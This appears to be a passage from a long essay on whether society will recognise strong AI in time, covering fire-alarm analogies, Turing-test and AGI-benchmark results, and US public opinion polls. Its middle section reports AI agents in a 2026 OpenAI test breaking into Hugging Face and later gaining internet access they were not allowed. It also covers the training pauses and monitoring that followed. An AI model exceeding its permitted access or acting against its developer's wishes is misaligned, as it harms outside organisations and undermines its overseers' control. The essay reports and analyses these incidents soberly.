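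Grace first noted that people often ignore real fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, an alarm also rang, and the people sitting with actors still didn't leave. In 1979 a fire at a Woolworths store killed ten people, all of them in the restaurant, where some customers had wanted to finish their meals, though Grace was not sure how far this explains the deaths. When alarms do work, she thought, it is often because they wake people up, make an unbearable noise or convey an institution's order to leave. They also let a nervous person point to something other than his own judgement. A striking result in AI can give a few people at a time something to point to, without convincing everyone at once.

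Her other evidence was that societies have taken precautions against many dangers without any single moment of agreement:

- **The ozone layer.** A few scientists raised the problem first. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences judged the evidence strong, and bans on the chemicals responsible followed.
- **Genetic engineering.** A small number of biologists worried about certain experiments, and concern grew until the field held a conference on safety at Asilomar in California, though some scientists objected until the end.
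- **Nuclear weapons.** Hiroshima came closest to an alarm that the whole world heard, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, when the United States bombed Nagasaki.

These cases are good evidence that groups can act before a danger is beyond dispute, but they also show how long it can take. Chemists published the warning about ozone in 1974, and governments signed the treaty that phased out the chemicals thirteen years later. The biologists needed only about three years to get from the first worries to official rules, but they were a small profession with little money at stake. With climate change, emissions rose through decades of growing concern. If strong AI arrives in 2080, even the slowest of these responses would leave time to prepare. If Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, people would have had about as long to act on AI as they did on ozone, counting from Bostrom's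 book in 2014, and would have to take the last steps very quickly.

Grace conceded that the usual process "doesn't look obviously up to the challenge". She also questioned whether it is the groups who are mistaken. Three people who all find some smoke unremarkable have more evidence between them than one nervous person, and perhaps people alone are too easily frightened. The smoke in the experiment was harmless, after all. But a good decision would also depend on how bad each mistake would be. Walking down a corridor to report steam takes a minute, while staying in a real fire can be fatal, so even a small chance of fire should have been enough to make people get up.

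Being the first to raise the alarm can be risky. In April 2022 a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways to do good, published *It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm*. The author soon retracted the post, called it "rash and ill-conceived" and apologised, while standing by the estimate of when roughly human-level AI might arrive. The author regretted the post partly because it had no clear goal, but other people with similar estimates could easily have concluded that it was safer to keep quiet.

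Seven months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, which the online guide describes as a partial alarm because it made far more people aware of AI and led to more work on safety. This fits Grace's view better than Yudkowsky's. The release made it much easier to raise the question of how close AGI was, though it did not settle it.

### The attack on Hugging Face and the pauses that followed

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Russian magazine Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности* reports that Hugging Face announced the attack first, and OpenAI said some days later that its own models had carried it out during a test. By OpenAI's account, the attack ran from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July, a week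 after it ended.

If any event before strong AI could serve as an alarm, this looked like a good candidate. Machines had acted against their developer's wishes and harmed a real organisation, and nobody seriously disputed it. Developers reacted within weeks:

| When | Developer | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Research use of its leading models for work that involved running code or going online | Temporarily |
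| August | OpenAI | One kind of training for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned run of that kind | Until 28 August |
| September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until 1 October |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training for its next flagship model | At least six weeks |

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach* reports that, up to August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and introduced closer monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Profile reports that Nvidia led the formation of an alliance of more than 100 organisations to develop security standards for AI agents. Employees of AI companies also signed an open letter that summer. Signing a letter can help overcome pluralistic ignorance, since each signature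 shows the others that they are not alone.

The September pause began after a research model gained internet access it was not supposed to have. Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents* calls it the company's second halt in three months and reports that OpenAI expected to need more. Training resumed six days after that announcement. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this on 23 October and said it had told over 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its main safeguards, but they had not checked the fixes.

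Anthropic's delay was the longest and followed no incident. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the start of training from November to January to strengthen its safeguards, and would wait longer if they were still not good enough. Smaller research projects continued, and the company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security work.

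Yudkowsky was right that people would not agree on what such an event meant. In September OpenAI stopped training its best models, while President Trump called concerns about AI exaggerated and said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But Yudkowsky was writing about how close strong AI is, and most of this disagreement was about a different question. The attack showed that developers could lose control of their agents, which is a good reason to improve security, but it did not show how close strong AI was. Someone who thinks strong AI is fifty years away could have supported every one of these pauses.

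The months after the attack also fit Grace's account of concern that builds gradually. The measures first covered certain uses of certain models, and by September they extended to the training of OpenAI's most capable ones. By November a competitor was delaying work even though no accident had prompted it. Hornstein reported in September, in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers*, that the companies' talk of slowing down had itself alerted more people outside Silicon Valley and Washington. But concern also eased at times. Most of the pauses ended within weeks, and a pause delays the work by no more than its own length. With METR's time horizons doubling about every four months, a two-week pause delays progress by about a ninth of a doubling, and a six-week pause by about a third.

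Companies could also save money by waiting. The Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, only 27% of it to serve paying users. The other $6.5 billion covered training, research and free users, among other things, so slower development could improve profits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, had already attributed the companies' promises to commercial motives in September. Such a motive makes the pauses weaker evidence that the companies were worried, but it may also have made pausing easier. Grace observed that people take precautions more readily when they can give a reason other than fear, so pausing is less embarrassing for a company that can tell investors it is saving money.

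The comparison with the smoke-filled room fails because the incentives differ. The students could leave without losing anything, so mainly embarrassment kept them there. An AI developer that stops alone may lose customers and staff to competitors who carry on, even if all of them privately agree about the danger. An alarm that everybody believed would remove the embarrassment but not the competition. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, published in August, Siegler (2026) compared the mood to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers have to slow down and nobody may overtake. He pointed out that the AI companies had made no such formal agreement.

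People would have to set up such a flag in advance. Grace made the same point about fire alarms, which exist because somebody decided beforehand how much smoke should set them off and what everyone should do next. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November that perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, might help companies coordinate a slowdown. Developers could, for example, agree to stop for outside checks whenever a model passed a certain score. Any such score would be only a rough guide to what a model can do, but it could still be useful, just as smoke detectors are useful even though they can't tell a house fire from burnt toast. The plan would work only if the developers agreed on the score before any of them reached it, and if outsiders could measure the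 models that companies keep to themselves.

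## Why its arrival may be recognised only afterwards

People would find it much harder to agree on a test score that marked the arrival of strong AI than on one that made developers stop for checks. People have proposed tests of machine intelligence since 1950. When a machine has passed one, most people have decided that the test didn't measure intelligence after all.

The *AI effect* is the tendency to stop treating the solution to a problem as evidence of intelligence once a program has found it. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of the field, described this in her book *Machines Who Think*. In about 1970 the computer scientist Larry Tesler remarked that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. If this were literally true, nobody could ever date the arrival of strong AI. Each ability would stop counting as intelligence on the day a machine gained it, so machines could gain every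 ability without anyone ever calling them intelligent.

### Chess, Go and five minutes of conversation

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent, and might sometimes prefer to talk about poetry. In 1996, when IBM's Deep Blue first won a game against the world champion, Hofstadter said he used to believe chess required thought and now realised it didn't. Deep Blue played very differently from people, examining about 100 million positions a second.

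Go has far too many possible moves for that method to work on its own. In July 1997 the New York Times suggested that a computer victory at Go would be a sign of real artificial intelligence, and quoted the astrophysicist Piet Hut as saying that it might take a hundred years or longer. Less than 19 years later, in March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. But AlphaGo could only play Go, so few people thought that human-level AI had arrived.

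Turing's imitation game seemed a better test, because the interrogator can ask about anything. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. In each game an interrogator spent up to five minutes exchanging typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then had to say which was the person. These are the results from 1,023 games:

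| Machine | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% |
| LLaMA 3.1, playing the same character | 56% |
| LLaMA 3.1, with no character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with no character | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with no character | 21% |

Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than the 50% expected from random guessing, so they found it more convincing than the real people. It played a shy 19-year-old who liked video games, usually wrote fewer than five words at a time and didn't claim to know much.

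The result fulfilled Turing's 1950 forecast about 25 years late. He had expected interrogators to tell human from machine correctly at most 70% of the time, and they did so only 27% of the time when GPT-4.5 played a character. But the threshold was low. GPT-4.5 also met it without playing a character, and even ELIZA, a program that mostly turns people's statements back into questions, missed it by only seven percentage points.

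Very little followed from the result. About two weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI announced that it would withdraw GPT-4.5 from its service for developers, because a cheaper model did about as well. Jones and Bergen concluded that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems, which is not the same as intelligence. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were unusually likely to be right when they chose a player as the human because it didn't know something, so a machine could fail the test by knowing too much.

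### Telling a bad test from a moved goalpost

People can reasonably drop a test when a machine passes it in a way that shows the test measured something narrower than they had thought. Chess is an example, because Deep Blue couldn't do anything else. But people can also drop a test just because they don't like the conclusion, which is a bad reason.

One way to tell the reasons apart is to check whether anyone made the objection before a machine passed. Critics of the Turing test were already arguing in 1964 that people are too easily fooled to be good judges, so nobody invented that objection to avoid giving GPT-4.5 credit. Another is to ask whether the critic holds people to the same standard. Someone who thinks a model can't be intelligent because it confidently states falsehoods has to explain why people who do the same are intelligent. Finally, the critic should be able to say what a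 machine would have to do instead. If they say that nothing would be enough, their view doesn't depend on test results.

The best way to stop people from changing the criterion after a machine meets it is to write it down in advance. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet $20,000 on whether a computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. Under their rules, three judges interview each candidate for two hours, 24 times as long as a game in Jones and Bergen's study, and the machine has to fool at least two of them. Kapor could not then dispute that the machine had passed, though he could still deny that it was intelligent.

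A criterion can still be bad even if it is fixed in advance. Hofstadter published his mistaken prediction about chess 17 years before Deep Blue's first win against the champion.

### Ten abilities and one score

The most detailed attempt to fix a criterion is the scoring scheme that Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, applied to GPT-4 and GPT-5. They based it on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. Each of ten abilities is worth ten points, and a total of 100 counts as AGI:

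| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The total rose by 30 points in 29 months. At that pace it would reach 100 in early 2029. But three of the ten abilities didn't improve at all, and if their trends continued, the total would never reach 100. Neither calculation is a good forecast, but the gap between them shows why it is hard to date the arrival of human-level AI when abilities are uneven. By this scheme, GPT-5 was already past the human standard in some ways, with full marks in mathematics, but it was nowhere near it in others and couldn't store a single new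 long-term memory.

The date also depends on how one combines the scores. An average lets strengths make up for weaknesses. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposed a different way of scoring AGI, and there are many others. One simple way to penalise imbalance is the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the ten scores, each as a fraction of ten, and takes the tenth root. GPT-5's geometric mean is zero because it scores zero for storing memories. A single point there would raise its average only from 57% to 58%, but its geometric mean would jump to 49%, which would look like a breakthrough.

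Critics have found other gaps in the scheme. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, praises it for using established tests and a clear comparison group, well-educated adults, but notes that the scheme doesn't specify whether a system that performs well only when prompted should count. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) objects that available tests don't cover everything general intelligence needs, so better scores can't show that a system has it.

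*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly argued about general intelligence without using the research on human testing, where the term has a definition. Psychologists use it to mean whatever explains why people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. This is partly why an employer can use exam results to help predict how a candidate will do at work the exams didn't cover. GPT-5's scores show how risky the same inference is for a machine. The scoring scheme can also penalise people for things that have little to do with intelligence. For example, a deaf mathematician would lose points for hearing, but nobody would doubt her general intelligence.

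The next argument about the criterion may be over long-term memory. *Position* (2026) argues that AGI needs *explicit memory*, the kind people use to recall facts and events, and that language models lack it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model can keep notes during long programming jobs and search its earlier work. Such notes might serve the same purpose as explicit memory. But a man with amnesia may manage quite well at work by keeping a good diary, and most people would still say that he has amnesia.

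### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026 the journal Nature published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, who argued that AI already has human-level intelligence. (Leon Bergen is not the Bergen who ran the Turing test study.) Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do.
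2. It doesn't have to be perfect or master every field, because no person does, and it doesn't have to work like a brain.
3. People judge one another's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines in the same way.
4. By that standard, the best language models qualify.

In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues used. The lowest is ordinary literacy and conversation. The next is expert performance, such as gold medals in academic olympiads, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The highest is revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues thought that the best models had reached the first two levels, and that hardly any humans reach the third.

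In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied that this redefines AGI. They say the term originally meant flexible, reliable competence in unfamiliar situations, which high test scores don't establish. They cite a study in which models and people often agreed about which news sources were reliable, but the models stayed confident where people withheld judgement for lack of evidence. This illustrates how similar answers can hide a difference that matters at work.

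Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but a capability can exist for a long time before it affects the economy. They also say that models struggle with long tasks, but the length of the tasks models can complete has grown quickly.

Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* drew further objections from its readers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin wrote that a large enough table, listing a suitable reply to every possible conversation, could pass any typed test without being intelligent. Nobody could build such a table, because even a vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^30 possible ten-word messages and 10^90 possible sequences of three such messages, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin replied that the table's size doesn't matter, because the example shows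 that good answers don't prove intelligence. He may be right, but his objection matters little for dating strong AI in the forecasters' sense, since a table that could do all of people's intellectual work would count.

Another reader, Daniel Story, noticed that the comment defines general intelligence by what humans can do, then dismisses the demand for a body as a bias towards humans. *Turing cycles* (2026) similarly complains that Chen and colleagues slip from general intelligence to AGI, and adds that the question itself is the bigger problem.

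For strong AI, the comment is weakest on autonomy. Chen and colleagues accept that models don't set their own goals, but compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be intelligent even though it only answered questions. That is a reasonable view of intelligence, but much intellectual work consists of noticing things nobody has asked about. An accountant who answers every question correctly but never mentions a missing invoice isn't doing the job properly. Today's models could therefore be generally intelligent, as Chen and colleagues use the term, without being strong AI.

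The two sides disagree more about what should count as AGI than about what the models can do. Gary Marcus, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the ten-ability scheme, so he has already endorsed a criterion. If a system ever scores 100%, he will have to accept that it is AGI or explain what the scheme left out. Chen and colleagues say that there is no "bright line" test and that any exact threshold is arbitrary. They are probably right, but this means their definition can't give AGI an exact date of arrival.

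Others had made similar claims before. *Position* lists Microsoft researchers who called GPT-4 an early, incomplete form of AGI in 2023 and an OpenAI researcher who said that models like o1 had achieved AGI, but describes both as minority views. According to *Pathways to AGI* (2026), Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, suggested that some models were already a kind of AGI, noting that Claude could write code about as well as the company's top engineers. This is evidence about only one occupation.

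In late 2026 Altman went further, telling a conference in Abu Dhabi that AI was now smarter than the best scientists in most cases. Dir.bg's *Сам Алтман твърди, че изкуственият интелект вече е по-умен от най-добрите учени*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that he gave no concrete evidence. He and Amodei run companies that sell these models, which is a reason to want more evidence than their word.

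### One model with two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at a press briefing and suggested that future observers might look back on Astra as the model that marked its arrival. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that AGI had become a marketing term.

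Astra's best-known result was on ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by trying things. People can solve every game. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, the foundation that created the test, gives two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. The foundation ran Astra with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to a task and controls what it remembers.

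The standard harness gives every developer's model the same simple interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the notes it has written down. The other harness uses OpenAI-designed features that preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With those features, Astra scored 96.7% even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored with the standard harness. The fair comparison, 62.7% with 7.8%, still shows a huge improvement.

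The standard harness is better for comparing models, since they all face the same conditions. But it is a strange way to test a mind, a bit like making someone play chess while forgetting their plans after every move, except for what they wrote down. The people who took the test could remember what they had been thinking, so OpenAI's harness is arguably closer to the human conditions. ARC Prize still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness.

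Both sides had taken their positions before Astra's result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official set-up in July, although only after Sol did badly. When ARC Prize launched the test in March, it warned that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In September it repeated that it was not claiming Astra was AGI, even though the model, using OpenAI's features, had needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks.

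That is a fair reason not to treat the test as proof. But ARC Prize is already planning harder tests and hasn't said which result would be enough. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. No finite set of games could fully establish that, so there may always be room for another test.

### A historian in 2126

Imagine a historian in 2126 who has every test result, company record and economic statistic from the previous century, and has to say when human-level AI arrived. Nobody can know what she will find. But suppose, purely as an illustration, that each of the forecasts below turns out to be exactly right:

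| What she looks for | Basis for the date | Year |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that passes for human in a five-minute chat | Jones and Bergen's experiment | 2025 |
| General intelligence as Chen and colleagues define it | Their comment in Nature | 2026 at the latest |
| A full score on the ten human abilities | The trend in the total from Hendrycks and colleagues | 2029 |
| AI that matches a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks | The October 2026 poll of researchers | 2029 to 2031 |
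| Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | The December 2024 survey | 2042 |
| AI that beats the 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical work | The 2026 expert panel | 2050 |
| AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution | Karnofsky's 50% date | 2060 |
| Machines that could carry out every occupation | The December 2024 survey | 2098 |
| Artificial general intelligence, if no machine can have it | *Why machines will still not rule the world* | Never |

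Excluding "never", the dates run from 2025 to 2098, a spread of 73 years. The survey's dates for tasks and occupations can't both be right, but even without 2098 the spread is 35 years.

Choosing one definition would narrow the range of dates but not give her an exact one. Suppose she chooses strong AI and divides intellectual work into 1,000 kinds, and machines catch up with people in these at a steady rate between 2020 and 2060. They would match people at half of them by 2040 and at 95% by 2058. Her date would therefore be 18 years later if she required "almost all" rather than "most".

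She would still have advantages over people living through the change. She could see which models companies had used privately before releasing anything as good. She would know which mathematical proofs had survived checking, and whether searchable notes had proved an adequate substitute for memory. People at the time might have to rely on figures that were still changing. The Next Web reports that OpenAI altered five of the scores in its Astra announcement after publishing it. One of them, the rate at which the model made things up on an internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again.

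Historians have had the same trouble with the industrial revolution. Arnold Toynbee's lectures, published in 1884, made the term popular in English about a century after the changes began, and historians still disagree about when the revolution started. But the British Parliament passed its first law on working conditions in cotton mills in 1802, more than 80 years before the lectures were published.

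## What the public sees, believes and attends to

The British Parliament could regulate cotton mills in 1802, before anyone had heard of an industrial revolution, because people could see the mills. Strong AI may be harder to see. People might expect it soon but rarely think about it, or think about it often but do nothing. *Salience* is how much an issue is on people's minds, whatever they believe about it. The public could be late to believe, to pay attention or to act, and the polls, nearly all American, suggest a different answer for each.

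### Earlier dates than the experts give

Surveys have found for years that most people expect strong AI soon, although one might expect them to think it is far away if society is going to notice it too late. In 2018, researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) asked 2,000 American adults about machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the typical person. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* reports that the median respondent saw a 54% chance of such machines by 2028. People with degrees in computing or engineering gave somewhat later dates than other people, but still earlier than AI researchers did.

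The Sentience Institute, a non-profit research group, asked similar questions in its AIMS survey, which covered 3,500 Americans in one round in 2021 and two in 2023. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, the median respondent in 2023 expected AGI in two years, and both human-level AI and superintelligence in five.

| Survey | Public's 50% date | Experts' 50% date |
|---|---|---|
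| A study by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, cited by GovAI | 2039 | 2061 |
| GovAI, 2018 | Slightly before 2028 | 2061 (Grace's 2016 survey) |
| AIMS, 2023 | 2028 | 2047 (Grace's 2023 survey) |

Part of the gap between the researchers' and the public's forecasts comes from the wording of the questions. Grace asked researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is harder than matching human performance. But Walsh asked both groups about high-level machine intelligence, and the public's date was still 22 years earlier.

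Since then, experts' forecasts have moved closer to the public's. Their date for the strict definition fell to 2042 in the December 2024 survey, and researchers polled in October 2026, using a looser definition, gave a median of about 2029 to 2031. That is close to what ordinary Americans said in 2023, so if strong AI does arrive around 2030, the experts' earlier forecasts will have been further off than the public's.

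People may not hold these beliefs firmly, though. The AIMS respondents expected AGI three years before human-level AI, although most researchers use the two terms to mean much the same thing. They also expected human-level AI and superintelligence at the same time. Some may have taken "general" to mean "able to do many different things", which arguably described ChatGPT already. Others probably had no date in mind before taking the survey.

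The public is also much more cautious in forecasting particular abilities than in forecasting human-level AI. The Forecasting Research Institute puts some of its questions to a sample of the public as well as to experts and superforecasters. Todd reports that his forecast for the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro was far too low, but still well above the average in all three groups. So people expected human-level AI within a few years but underestimated how well AI would soon write programs. Grace's researchers were inconsistent in a similar but milder way, since their date for human-level AI moved much more than their dates for the tasks it would have to do.

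One possible explanation is that people answer the AGI question from a general impression of how fast things are changing, but answer the test-score question by starting from the present score and adding a bit, so one answer need not affect the other.

The public is also more likely than experts to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. In 2024 Pew, an American polling organisation, surveyed more than 5,000 adults and about 1,000 AI experts, and it published the comparison in 2025. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the 2026 U.S. Elections* (2026), a press release from EIN Presswire, reports that 64% of the public in Pew's survey expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of the experts.

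Far fewer people worry about their own job. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year before. Many people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs but not their own, although the two questions differ, and someone close to retirement could sensibly answer yes to one and no to the other.

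### One per cent or 44%

Gallup, another polling organisation, regularly asks Americans what they think is the most important problem facing the country. People answer in their own words, so the question measures what is already on their minds. In July, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by telephone. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and the closest one is "advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than 0.5% of answers fell into that category, or about six people at most.

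Gallup's *Most Important Problem* shows that the share of Americans who named AI as the country's top problem reached 1% in August and stayed there in September, the months after the attack on Hugging Face. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Some people who said "jobs" or "the economy" may have been thinking of AI, but only 1% mentioned jobs.

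The results are very different when people rate issues from a list. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters said in the autumn that AI was very important to their vote. It ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion (46%) and gun policy (45%) and far behind the economy (84%). Among Democratic voters, 54% said AI was very important, compared with 34% of Republican voters.

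The two figures are compatible because voters can call any number of listed issues very important, and being reminded of an issue makes it seem more important. Someone who has never discussed AI may still feel it would be irresponsible to say it doesn't matter. The open-ended question measures salience better, while the list is better for finding out whether people would object if a politician raised the subject.

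In the same Pew survey, 41% of voters called environmental policy very important, and in September 1% of Gallup's respondents named the environment, pollution or climate change. By both measures, AI is now about as salient as the environment. The 1% figure for AI means that very few people put it first, but it doesn't by itself mean that the public is unaware of AI, since society has clearly noticed climate change.

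The press release cites a YouGov poll from December 2025 in which 77% of respondents were concerned that AI could pose a risk to humanity. Nearly all of them expressed this concern only when somebody else raised it.

### Three waves of attention

In May 2014 Tomasik expected people to debate AI policy heavily "in the coming decades". He thought that awareness of AI might build up gradually, or that an "AI Sputnik moment" might cause a surge of interest. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, had shocked Americans in 1957 by showing that the Soviet Union was ahead of them in space. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out that summer, and Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates began to talk about the dangers of AI. By February 2015 Tomasik reported that almost every major news outlet had covered the subject, far sooner than he had imagined.

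His standard was an article or two per outlet, so the wave may have reached journalists much more than their readers. In *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz (2017) counted mentions of AI in thirty years of the New York Times. They found that coverage had risen sharply since 2009, several years before Bostrom's book, and was consistently more hopeful than fearful. Worry about losing control of AI had grown in the most recent years, as one would expect if the book and the celebrities had some effect.

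The second wave followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and changed public opinion much more clearly than the first. In Pew's polls, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. The Sentience Institute also found people significantly more concerned in 2023 than in 2021. Only 23% of its respondents trusted AI companies to put safety before profits, and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans.

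Concern then levelled off. Pew's figure was still 50% in June 2025, although AI systems had improved enormously in the meantime. Public concern jumped when millions of people could try a new kind of product for themselves, but it didn't track progress month by month.

The third wave came in 2026 and was largely about *data centres*, which are warehouses full of computers. AI companies need very large ones to train and run their models. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports that by May seven in ten Americans opposed building an AI data centre near them, and 48% of all Americans were strongly opposed.

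Tomasik was right that society wouldn't ignore AI forever, but attention came sooner than he expected. This counts against the claim that the public will notice late. However, the first two waves of attention were about AI in general, and the third has been mostly about electricity and water, so the public isn't necessarily paying more attention to strong AI.

### What voters did in November 2026

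In March, GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* (2026) quoted political analyst Noah Daponte-Smith, who expected AI to be "background music" in the congressional elections. He thought it would make people more anxious about the economy without becoming the main subject of the campaign.

Data centres were an important but secondary issue for many voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) describes an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But voters could name several factors. CBS News (2026) found that about nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said the same of the cost of living. When voters had to choose one issue from a list, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

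Voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures to limit data centres, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an analysis by survey researchers. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), from a think tank that favours light regulation, notes that 21 of the approved measures were in Ohio. Some measures were outright bans, while others only changed zoning rules or required official approval. The total is therefore weaker evidence of national opinion than it first appears, though 19 approvals outside Ohio is still a lot.

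It is harder to say whether the issue won seats for Democrats. In August the researchers had asked 1,000 adults about data centres and how they planned to vote. Among the 65% who opposed a data centre in their community, 48% planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition was still linked to voting Democratic after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and background. But this doesn't prove that data centres changed anyone's vote, because people who were already angry with the government may have turned against data centres too. President Trump's approval rating was 38%, so his party would probably have lost seats anyway.

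The reasons people gave are more relevant to strong AI. In the same survey, 28% mentioned damage to the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of water and electricity. Another 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry. Together, the three local complaints were about four times as common as complaints about AI itself.

There is some evidence that opposition to data centres goes with a negative view of AI. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that these voters opposed data centres near them. People who expected AI to help society were more open to one. Someone who dislikes AI for other reasons can still cite the water supply when asked about a data centre. Water is also an effective argument at a planning meeting, where the end of human employment isn't up for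 discussion.

A few politicians did talk about the larger danger. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used his victory speech to attack the "titans of Silicon Valley" for warning that their own technology could cause human extinction. Two weeks later, Croxton (2026) reported in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, on a news site for government technology staff, that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as the following year. Anyone looking for such forecasts could find them easily.

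These results show that the public can act quickly on AI. Nazzaro and Frazin report that Democrats took up the issue only about a year before the election. Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had called his state the future "epicenter of AI development". He later announced a halt to new data centre permits, but still lost to an opponent who wanted a firmer ban. Interest groups on both sides of the AI regulation debate spent roughly $60 million on one Democratic primary in Manhattan, according to the press release.

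Little of this prepares anyone for strong AI. A company refused permission in Ohio can build in another state or abroad, and Cato notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion of data centres in Malaysia. Even if restrictions cost the industry a tenth of its computing power, the delay would be short. The compute behind the largest training runs grows about 4.5-fold a year, and at that rate a loss of 10% takes less than a month to make up:

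ln(1 ÷ 0.9) ÷ ln 4.5 ≈ 0.07 years

Restrictions would matter much more if they spread widely enough to slow the growth. That could happen, but slowing it does not seem to have been the goal of most people who voted for them.

In an October AP-NORC poll, reported in Boston 25 News' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, about four in ten voters said new laws on AI should be a high priority for the next Congress. About eight in ten said the same of the cost of living, and about seven in ten of ending the war with Iran. Regulating AI was about as popular a priority as investigating the Trump administration, which many politicians had campaigned on.

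### Why attention might come late
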